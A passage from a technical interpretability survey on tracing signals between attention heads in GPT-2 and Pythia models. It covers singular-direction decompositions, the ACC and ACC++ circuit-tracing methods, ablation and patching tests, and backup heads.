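| Ordinary | Nearly constant | Common background |
| Ordinary | Varies, little of it from this writer | The reader listens mainly to other writers |
| Ordinary | Varies, much of it from this writer | A broadcast that may include this reader |

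In the last case, the geometry can't show whether the reader uses the signal. Replacing v·x with its average at that reader alone would test this directly.

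## Finding the few directions a pair uses

One head can pass a signal to another along a single direction and the pair can still get an ordinary composition score, because the score averages that direction with all the others the first head writes along. To find such a channel, researchers split a head into parts that each write along a single direction, then score the parts separately.

### Scoring one part at a time

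In the earlier notation, the OV matrix of a GPT-2 small head is a sum of 64 rank-one parts, W = Σ τ_l a_l b_lᵀ, where part l reads along b_l and writes along a_l with gain τ_l. If one part replaces the whole matrix in the composition score, its gain cancels. The score then depends only on the angles between its output direction and the reader's input directions:

C_l² = Σ_k p_k cos²θ_kl

The C² of the whole head is a weighted average of the parts' C_l² values, where each weight q_l is that part's share of the writer's squared gain. One high value among 64 therefore hardly changes the whole-head score.

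In the earlier example, two GPT-2 heads with equal gains share one direction and otherwise align at chance. C² for the whole writing head is 1.2 times its chance value of 1/768. The part of the head that writes along the shared direction has C_l² = 1/64, 12 times chance. Compared with random rotations, that part is 65 standard deviations above the mean, while the whole writing head is only about eight above.

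The other 63 parts also make a good control. They come from the same head and are scored against the same reader, so anything that raises all of that head's scores cancels in the comparison. A direction that most components share can lie in a single part, so its effect doesn't cancel. Scoring that part against many other readers shows whether it contains such a direction.

Splitting the reader too gives 4,096 cosines per pair of heads, or 117 million over all of GPT-2 small's candidate channels. Among that many, random directions would produce a few as high as 0.2. Splitting only the writer avoids this and keeps a signal whole if the reader receives it through several of its own directions.

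### One-dimensional channels in GPT-2

Merullo and colleagues introduced this decomposition and tried it on known links from the indirect-object circuit. They number a head's parts from zero in descending order of gain, so 8.6.2 is the part of head 8.6 with the third-largest gain. When paired with the name mover 9.9, 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the mean for all parts of head 8.6. That is high for this test, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation it is measured against, so none of the head's 64 parts can score more than about eight standard deviations above the mean.

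| Link | Enters through | Parts that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 into S-inhibition head 7.9 | Values | Two: 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 into name mover 9.9 | Queries | One in each head |
| Previous-token head 4.11 into induction head 5.5 | Keys | None |

Merullo and colleagues tested the query channel by setting the gain of one part to zero and running the edited model. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though the effect was weak for head 7.3.

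Such a small drop could mean that the part matters little or that the other three heads compensate for its loss. The opposite experiment supports the second explanation. When the researchers kept only the best-scoring part of each S-inhibition head and deleted the other 63, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the part with the largest gain, the score fell to 0.04, so a head's strongest output direction was a poor guide to what the name mover reads.

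They also worked out what the signal contains, using 100 prompts with the correct name first and 100 with the repeated name first. They replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that part 8.10.1 writes along. Multiples of one sign made head 9.9 attend less to whichever name came first, and multiples of the other sign made it attend less to the second name. Random heads and other parts had no such effect. Since the replacement bypasses head 8.10's own attention, the signal can't include anything copied from the names, only a position, first or second.

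The duplicate-token channel worked similarly in two dimensions. Adding combinations of the output directions of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 at one name's position, just before the S-inhibition heads, changed which of the names head 9.9 avoided. The same two directions also separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well in random token sequences with some repeats inserted.

Changing the model's attention does not necessarily change its answer, so Merullo and colleagues also swapped the signal in the inhibition channel between prompts that differed minimally. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name on average and made it choose the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimized for this task by gradient descent removed 111.5%, reversing the preference on average, and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases. The directions read from the weights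 therefore had most of the effect of the optimized one.

The channel also has a limited capacity. In another task, the prompt lists several objects, then lists all but one of them again, and the model must name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the signal along the main directions of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made head 9.9 attend to different places in the list, but with nine or ten objects the regions became small and started to break up. Setting the signal to the region for the correct place raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. Because this intervention uses the answer, it is evidence about how the channel works, not a way to improve the model.

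### High scores without the expected effect

Part 8.3.0 has the highest composition score with head 9.9 of any part in the earlier layers, yet removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to have a different function. In short test sentences, it gave about 35% of its attention to a noun that suited the current verb and about 5% to one that didn't. Merullo and colleagues added a large multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the stream in passages where head 8.3 was active. Head 9.9's average attention to the token that head 8.3 had selected rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect varied between passages.

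There may well be a channel between 8.3 and 9.9 that the indirect-object task doesn't use. But the evidence for this channel is much weaker than for 8.6.2, even though the channel's score is higher. The decomposed score is good for choosing what to test, but a high-ranking candidate still needs to be tested.

Finding channels without a known starting point is also harder than these results may suggest. Merullo and colleagues report recovering almost the whole circuit from the weights, but they started from 7.9.6, a part they already knew was important, and judged by eye which heads stood out. They did find a similar channel in Pythia-160M, where a single part of head 6.6 dominates that head's link to name mover 9.5.

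### Which directions a head uses on one prompt

Weights can't show which of a head's directions matter for a particular input. For that, the SVD has to be combined with the activations. If the QK matrix has query-side directions u_k, key-side directions v_k and gains σ_k, the attention logit (leaving out the √64) splits into 64 terms:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

A term is large only if the stream at i has a large component along u_k and the stream at j has one along v_k. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, computed these terms for GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts. When a head gave more than half its attention to one token, a few terms usually accounted for the logit. Head 8.6 repeatedly used the same six or so directions, while head 3.0, which has to compare whole tokens to find duplicates, used a broad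 set.

Head 4.11 mainly used one direction to find the previous token, but no single part of its output stood out in what the induction head read from it. We therefore can't infer a channel's width from how many directions the writing head uses for its own attention.

Franco and Crovella's counting rule favors small counts. They discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less and count the rest, which often leaves two or three. Cancellation can make such a count small even when no term is special. For example, the sum of 64 independent normal terms with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a standard deviation of 8, and the five largest terms typically add up to about 9. The filtering results are more convincing evidence that the selected directions matter. When Franco and Crovella ranked the earlier heads by their full contribution to head 10.0's query, many heads in the middle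 layers scored highly and the known writers didn't stand out. Head 8.6, a known writer, did stand out when they used only the selected directions.

### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, formalized this idea as the problem of attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends from one token to another, the task is to find the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head wouldn't have attended to the second token without what those components wrote in that subspace.

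Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method and named the new version ACC++. On the query side, it has four steps:

1. Choose a head, the position i it attends from and the position s it attends to.
2. Split the stream vector at i into the outputs of the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs.
3. Project each output o onto each direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and it adds σ_k (u_k · o)(v_k · x_j) to the logit of each source position j. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, 118 components and 64 directions give 7,552 candidates.
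4. Score the candidates by their effect on the attention weight at s after softmax. Remove them from the highest score down, recomputing the attention weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates are the signals. A separate run for the key side projects onto v_k and removes a candidate at all source positions at once.

The scores in the last step come from integrated gradients, a method that adds up a quantity's effect as the input grows from zero to its actual size. Let c_j be what a candidate adds to the logit of position j, and let p(t) be the attention weights after multiplying all logits by t. The candidate's score is

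∫₀¹ p_s(t) (c_s − Σ_j p_j(t) c_j) dt

The bracket compares what the candidate adds at s with the attention-weighted average of what it adds across all positions. A candidate that raises every logit equally scores zero, which is correct because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

The original ACC replaced softmax with a linear measure, the logit at s minus the average logit elsewhere, which can rank candidates in the wrong order. Suppose the logits are 4 at s and 3 and −6 at two rivals. One candidate added 2 at s, and another lowered the weaker rival by 6. The linear measure scores the first candidate 2 and the second 3. But removing the first cuts the attention on s from 0.73 to 0.27, while removing the second only cuts it to 0.72, because the weaker rival would have received little attention anyway. Integrated gradients ranks them correctly, with scores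 of about 0.46 and 0.11.

The threshold is k/n, where n is the number of positions the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. The indirect-object task uses k = 2.5, so removal at the 15th token stops when attention falls below 0.17. Franco and colleagues chose this range because the distribution of attention weights bends there, but acknowledge having no principled rule for setting it.

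To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, works out why each head attended where it did, and repeats this for the heads it finds. The table compares average circuit sizes on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a gendered pronoun, and completing a year with a larger number.

| Task | Model | Components: ACC | Components: ACC++ | Connections: ACC | Connections: ACC++ |
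|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Larger year | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Larger year | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

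The smaller circuits agreed with published ones about as well as the original ACC's did, so much of what ACC included was probably unnecessary. But the greedy rule can leave out real connections. If four heads supply the same signal and removing two of them takes attention below the threshold, the other two never enter the circuit. Removing what an ACC++ circuit contains is enough to break each attention decision, but the circuit may not contain everything that supported that decision.

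In all three models, most of the signals used only one singular direction. This fits what Merullo and colleagues found for the query channel, but it is partly a result of the method. ACC++ treats every direction of every component as a separate candidate and stops as soon as it can, whereas ACC chose components and directions separately and gave each component a larger subspace. Removing these narrow signals from the stream gives better evidence that they matter. Their removal substantially changed performance on the indirect-object task, even though the stream vectors before and after had a cosine of about 0.99. Removing random signals had much weaker effects.

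ACC++ explains where heads attend, so it covers queries and keys but doesn't separately explain signals that enter through values, such as the one from 3.0 into 7.9. It also doesn't trace what made an MLP write a signal. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses a similar framework that also covers values. In this framework, a head passes information between two tokens when they match a pair of QK directions and the source token also has a component along an input direction of the OV matrix.

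In models with rotary position embeddings, ACC++ applies the rotation to the stream vectors instead of the QK matrix, so each head needs only one SVD. This works if W_Q and W_K have full rank and aren't nearly rank-deficient, which Franco and colleagues checked. The drawback is that a given singular direction corresponds to a different direction of the actual stream at each position.

### Can people read the signals?

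Franco and colleagues traced 100 indirect-object prompts and tried to describe every signal in words. For each signal, they found the 40 pairs of tokens in ordinary text that activated it most, and a language model wrote a short description of what the pairs had in common. A different model then judged whether the description fitted each of 20 of those pairs and 20 random pairs. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the activating pairs significantly more often than the random ones, with a false discovery rate of 5%.

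| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into separate features, reach a median of 0.76 in earlier work. For a typical GPT-2 signal, the judge accepted about 17 of the 20 real examples but also eight or nine of the random ones. A signal counts as "interpretable" here if its description does better than chance, which is a fairly low standard. The share of interpretable signals is also lowest in the largest model, so signals in much larger models may not be interpretable.

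The signals nevertheless show differences that a list of heads would not. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by whether the correct name came first or second. Head 9.9 appeared in both groups, but its query-side signals in the two had a negative cosine. Merullo and colleagues' positional signal would produce this, because its sign changes with the order of the names. That sign change can't be the whole difference between the groups, though, because the grouping depended on which connections and directions appeared, not on their signs.

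### Why singular vectors might match features

All these methods assume that a head's singular directions correspond to features the network uses, which are directions that stand for particular concepts. This isn't obvious, because SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the features are perpendicular. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when singular directions should match features.

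In a toy model where every token is a sum of features, the features are known. One such model had 20 features in 10 dimensions. It had to reconstruct which features were present and attend to a token if one chosen feature was in the query and another in the key. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the gains followed the pairs' importance.

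The theory gives a slightly different answer. If x is the query feature and y the key feature, the best QK matrix has rank one, with singular vectors proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹ x and Σ_Y⁻¹ y

where Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how the features on each side spread over the stream's directions. If they spread evenly, these vectors are the features themselves. Otherwise, the head does better to read less along directions that many other features use.

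The formal theorem starts from a training target that already has the whitened form, and proves only that no other QK matrix reproduces the target's attention. There is still good reason to expect the whitened form, because it is the least-squares solution for responding to one pair of features and ignoring the rest.

So the cosine between writer and reader can be well below 1 even when the channel is perfect. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along g and 1 along h, and a writer adds the feature 0.6g + 0.8h. The best reader almost ignores g and reads along h, so the cosine is about 0.8. Whitening both sides, as in the last section, raises it to 1. A moderate score for a rank-one part may therefore reflect a reader that avoids background variation rather than a poor match.

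### Where the match breaks down

Nearly equal singular values are the simplest case. If a head detects two pairs of perpendicular features with equal gain, its QK matrix is x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ, up to a constant. The same matrix equals

½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂)ᵀ + ½(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)ᵀ

so SVD may return the sums and differences of the features instead of the features. Each then has a cosine of only 0.71 with a singular vector. An exact tie is unlikely in trained weights, but a close one is enough. With gains of 1 and 0.98, a perturbation of 0.01 that mixes the two directions can turn the singular vectors by 22.5°. It is safer to treat a run of nearly equal gains as one subspace and report how much signal falls in it, without naming directions inside it.

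Singular vectors can't all match features that aren't perpendicular, even when the gains differ. Suppose two query features have a cosine of 0.5, and the head pairs them with perpendicular key features. The singular vectors on the query side are again the normalized sum and difference of the two features, with gains of 1.22 and 0.71. Each feature has cosines of magnitude 0.87 and 0.5 with these vectors, so a signal that uses one feature appears to use two directions.

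In the toy model, the features a head needs became perpendicular to the others during training. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella trace this to the reconstruction loss, which penalizes overlap, and prove it for a simplified case with two pairs. A language model has no such loss. Predicting the next token may create similar pressure, but this is an assumption. In their 2024 paper, Franco and Crovella expected related features to be only nearly perpendicular, so each would use a few singular vectors instead of exactly one.

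A head can also need to represent more features than it has dimensions. With five dimensions and up to ten pairs, the toy head represented the most important pairs on separate singular vectors and the least important ones together on the weakest. The head could no longer distinguish the pairs that shared a vector, and inspecting its singular vectors doesn't separate them either.

Anisotropy weakens the theoretical case more than the experimental one. The guarantee of approximate alignment holds only when a measure of uneven spread is below 0.5. The researchers got values between 10 and 55 using sparse-autoencoder features as a stand-in for GPT-2's real ones. In a toy model with spread up to 50, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. But that test stretched the features along only one random direction and started with the important features perpendicular,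 conditions that are probably more favorable than those in a real model. The researchers acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may follow directions that many features share. They also mention evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical across heads, as would happen if they followed a shared direction.

Real features aren't available for comparison, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment, that a few terms should dominate the attention logit relative to the other tokens. In heads of Pythia-160M's indirect-object circuit, the terms became more concentrated over training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the gains removed the effect, so a few large gains don't explain it. Some of the largest terms came from directions with the smallest gains, so keeping only a head's strongest directions, as a rank cut-off does, could delete the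 channel.

This is good evidence that singular directions are a better basis than random ones for these heads, though it doesn't show that each direction is a feature. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses a different method that also supports dividing heads into individual directions. It describes learned masks that keep or suppress single directions, and these masks assign different roles to directions within the same name mover head.

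Analyzing each head separately may still be wrong for some computations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes a layer's query and key matrices without regard to head boundaries. Most of the resulting parts had nonzero weights in every head of the layer. According to the paper, this is only weak evidence that heads compute jointly, since nonzero weights can have little effect. If heads do compute jointly, separate SVDs would divide one channel among several heads, and each piece could look too weak to matter.

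## Confirming a channel by intervention

A high composition score means the weights permit a channel. Claiming that the reading component uses it requires interfering with the signal in a running model and seeing what changes.

### From a score to a claim of information flow

Take a writer whose output at some position is w, and a reader whose input there is x. Let the columns of U be those of the reader's input directions that the writer seems to use. The test has five steps:

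1. Run the model on real text and record Uᵀw wherever the reader takes input. If it hardly varies, nothing much passes on this text. Comparing it with Uᵀx shows how much of what the reader receives along these directions comes from this writer.
2. Give the reader x − UUᵀ(w − w̄) instead of x, where w̄ is the writer's average output. Every other component still receives x. Keep layer normalization's original divisor, so that the removal doesn't rescale the rest of the reader's input.
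3. Repeat the removal with matched random directions, and with other writers and readers from the same layers.
4. Measure the change in the reader's attention or output, and then in the model's behavior.
5. Measure the loss on unrelated text, to see whether the intervention simply damaged the model.

A random control direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream contains on average 1/768 of the writer's variance. If the tested direction contains 20%, removing it takes away about 150 times as much variance, which alone may explain a difference in effect. Better controls remove the same amount of variance, for example along other directions in which the writer's output varies.

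### What to put in place of the signal

Suppose a component writes a value of 4 along some direction when the repeated name comes first in a sentence and 6 when it comes second, and the two cases are equally common. When the name comes first, there are three obvious values that could replace the 4.

| Method | Value the reader receives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The reader loses the signal and also a constant it always had |
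| Mean ablation | 5 | The reader loses only the variation |
| Activation patching from the other kind of sentence | 6 | The reader receives the opposite message |

Zero ablation can do damage unrelated to the signal, because zero is far from any input the reading component normally receives. Mean ablation is less disruptive. Activation patching is more informative if you have a guess about what the signal encodes, because you can then predict a particular change and not just a worse result. To patch an activation, you store a component's activation on one input, then insert it while the model processes another.

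Projecting out the columns of V, as in x − VVᵀx, amounts to zero ablation along those directions, whichever component wrote there.

All of these methods can act on the whole stream or on one route. If you change w in the stream, the effect includes contributions from every later component that reads or relays it. Path patching limits the change to one reader. That reader receives x − w + w′, where w′ is the writer's output on the other input, while the components in between keep their original outputs. The model then runs as usual from the reader onward. Step 2 above applies the same idea, but it mean-ablates a few directions instead of replacing the writer's whole output.

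### Freezing a community of heads

Wang tested a group of heads, not a single channel. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens are unpredictable, but a model that can copy from its context predicts the second block well. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small these were 12.61 and 0.21 nats, which gives a gain of 12.40. (A rise of one nat divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.7.)

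The group was a community of 30 heads that a clustering algorithm found in the map of selected edges. Wang froze each head's attention-weighted average of the values, the 64 numbers that go into W_O, at its mean over all prompts and positions. A frozen head still writes a constant to the stream but no longer responds to the input. The controls were five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the group.

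| Frozen heads | Number | Gain destroyed | Control median | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five known induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

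Freezing the whole community raised loss on the second block to 11.76, while loss on the first stayed at 12.41, so the model had almost stopped copying.

The contrast between 94.7% and 1.9% makes the map look a little better than it should. Wang chose this community because it contained the five induction heads, which random sets mostly lack. A stricter control would add 25 random heads to those five. The intervention in the fourth row is more convincing, since it leaves the induction heads alone and still removes 72.9% of the gain.

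The second and third rows show that testing channels one at a time can mislead. Head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score into every induction head, yet freezing it alone has almost no effect. Freezing the other 24 heads does less damage than the most damaging of their five random controls, which destroyed 36.1%. Freezing all 25 together does severe damage. Several heads probably supply the induction heads with similar information, and any of them is enough.

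The experiment doesn't show that the community's members communicate with one another, because freezing a head cuts it off from all the components that read from it, both inside and outside the community. Path patching only the edges within the community would test whether the members communicate, and would also test the map more directly.

In other models, the controls often support only weak conclusions. The result is clear in GPT-2 medium, where freezing the community destroyed 93.4% and freezing the controls destroyed 2.0%. In Pythia-160m, the figures were 86.2% for the community and 27.4% for the layer-matched controls. The community in GPT-2 large has 184 heads, and freezing it added 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched controls had to include 222 of the community's heads, and they destroyed 90.5%.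 Random sets from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, but they weren't matched by layer. In GPT-Neo-125M, layer-matched random sets destroyed 97.1%, and Wang reports that model as a caveat, not as evidence.

A smaller experiment tests the scores themselves. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their combined coupling into the five induction heads and froze the top 1,000 (2.7% of all neurons). This removed 19.5% of the gain and raised loss on ordinary text by only 0.11 nats. Freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1% of the gain, and freezing just the top 100 ranked neurons removed less than 1%. So the ranking finds neurons that contribute to copying, though each contributes very little.

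### Deleting two directions

Wang's second test examines which directions of the residual stream matter, regardless of which components use them. It scales the weight matrices of all the heads, the embedding and the unembedding to the same size, then finds the ten directions they jointly use most. Because induction depends on position, it keeps the two directions that couple most strongly to token position relative to token identity. It then projects out both directions at the input of every layer and before the unembedding.

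The table compares these two directions with two random directions, the two coordinates with the largest activations, and the two largest principal components of the activations. Each cell gives the share of the induction gain destroyed, then the rise in loss (in nats) on ordinary text.

| Model | Wang's directions | Random | Largest coordinates | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 0.2% / 0.1 | 57.5% / 4.2 | 87.4% / 7.0 |
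| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 1.3% / 0.1 | 71.2% / 5.1 | 88.5% / 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 0.1% / 0.0 | −19.0% / 1.8 | 86.6% / 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / 8.1 | 3.0% / 0.2 | 35.4% / 2.4 | 42.0% / 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 0.2% / 0.0 | 83.5% / 6.9 | 78.0% / 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 0.2% / 0.0 | 36.5% / 8.4 | 84.5% / 8.2 |

The range of 82–96% across six models is weaker evidence of an effect specific to copying than it seems. A rise in loss of 8.6 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by more than 5,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models can barely predict text at all after the deletion, and their failure to copy is unsurprising.

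The GPT-2 results are better. In the small model, deleting Wang's directions raised loss on the first block only from 12.56 to 12.84, but raised loss on the second from 0.25 to 11.89. Deleting the principal components harmed copying about as much, or slightly more in the medium and large models, but harmed performance on ordinary text two to four times as much. In all three Pythia models, deleting Wang's directions harmed performance on ordinary text more than deleting the principal components did.

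The larger models provide one piece of evidence for specificity. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the two largest coordinates hurt performance on ordinary text nearly as much as deleting Wang's directions, but destroyed only 36.5% of the induction gain, so general damage doesn't necessarily eliminate copying. Choosing directions by position also matters, at least in Pythia-160m, where deleting the two most widely used directions destroyed only 46% of the gain.

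Random directions are the weakest comparison in the table because they contain so little of the stream's variance. Even this control failed in GPT-Neo-125M, where deleting two random directions destroyed 60–98% of the gain. Wang reasonably excluded that model, so the result covers six of the seven models in the survey.

Part of the text loss may come from the projection itself, which removes the average value along a direction as well as the variation. Later components may depend on that average. Replacing x with x − VVᵀ(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average stream vector, would keep the average and show how much of the damage comes from removing it. I would want to see that result before calling the Pythia directions a channel for induction.

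### Patches that create the effect they measure

Both of Wang's tests remove something, whereas patching inserts something and so carries a different risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can produce exactly the expected change through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

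Patching along a unit vector v changes the activation by (v·a′ − v·a)v, where a is the activation on the current input and a′ the one on the other input. Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two useless units, and patch from input 5 into input 1:

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by 4/√2 along v.
2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

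The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs and the second turned it into an effect. Neither could have done this alone.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model behave as if a chosen variable had changed, in this case which name came first. They trained one direction inside the layer-8 MLP, which contributes little to the known circuit, and another in the residual stream just after it. Both locations are between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

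An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer's neuron space have no effect on the stream. The researchers could therefore split the MLP direction into a part that reaches the stream and a part that doesn't. For the residual stream, they used the part that the name movers' queries can read.

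| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that reaches the stream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: the whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

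The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. The researchers found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't be evidence of anything the layer had learned. They expect such directions in nearly every MLP that sits between two communicating components, and recommend patching in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch.

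Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion" and saw these as discoveries about distributed representations. Activations generally vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. In the copying network, for example, the third unit, which everyone agrees is the faithful one, also has a disconnected part, and they calculated that only 20% of the unit's effect is left without that part.

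That figure depends on the length of the vector used for patching. The calculation uses the remainder left after the split, which is shorter than 1, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a unit vector. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling the remainder to unit length to make the drop larger, but it removes the drop, so the third unit keeps its full effect. The misleading direction then keeps its full effect too, because this network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, which makes the rescaled remainders identical. The test therefore can't tell the two apart here, though it can in a real MLP, which affects the stream along 768 directions.

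Their criticisms of the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. Switching 4.2% of answers is very little for a model that gets over 90% right, and they read it as a failure to find any structure in that MLP. The other measure can mislead, because a fall in one name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference for that name without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component out of several can matter without switching answers, which is fair in general. But the two groups agree on the facts, since Wu and colleagues also got about 4% in the MLP, and 70% in the residual stream.

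For measuring communication, the choice of word matters less than whether the signal is present without intervention, and in the MLP it mostly isn't. The problem is easier to avoid when you already know the reader. If you patch along the reader's singular input directions, one at a time, no part of the patched direction lies in the reader's null space, and the patch delivers only what the writer sends along that direction. Training a direction only to change the model's answers guarantees neither.

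### Backup components

Interventions can also miss a real channel, because the rest of the model may compensate. Suppose head A supplies 10 units of evidence for the right name, and a later head B supplies whatever is missing from 10. Removing either head alone leaves the total at 10, so only removing both reveals that the model depends on them.

The name movers in GPT-2 small have backups of roughly this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers changed the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

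Their method for finding such backups compares two measurements for each head:

growth = effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, whether it is important or irrelevant. In the example, B scores high because its contribution goes from zero to the full effect. Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect by the change in the model's output probabilities. With this score, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

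As a control, they also took 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the main name movers in depth and in the damage done by removing them. When they removed these sets, the backups' growth exceeded that of other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the main name movers specifically, not to damage in general.

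Backup behavior also occurs on ordinary training text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it there when they removed single heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. One cause is layer normalization, which divides the final stream vector by a measure of its length. If removing a head makes that vector 3% shorter, the division enlarges every remaining signal by about 3%. Another cause is a sparse set of neurons that normally erase part of what the head wrote, and erase less when the head is removed.

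Freezing later components at their original outputs or keeping the original divisor prevents this kind of compensation. When Gong and colleagues froze the backups they had found, removing the name movers sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

Freezing does not help when several writers already send the same signal in the intact model, as seems to happen with head 4.11. Those writers have to be removed together. There are far too many combinations to try them all, but the scores can help choose which to try first. The first candidates to remove alongside a given writer are the others that align with the same directions of the same reader.

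### Overlap between subspaces found by intervention

One can also find the subspaces by intervention first and then measure their overlap, which reverses the order described so far. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

For each of four tasks (months, weekdays, hours and plain addition), the researchers used DAS to find the subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer. Each subspace has 8 or 16 dimensions, while the stream has 4,096. Patching within these subspaces just after the layer-18 MLP produced the predicted answer on 85–98% of test pairs. The researchers then measured the principal angles between the subspaces for different tasks. The mean cosine of these angles peaked around layers 16–20, far above the mean for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces.

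This baseline, a mean cosine of only about 0.05, is too easy to beat because training started every subspace inside the main principal components of the activations. A covariance-matched baseline would have been fairer.

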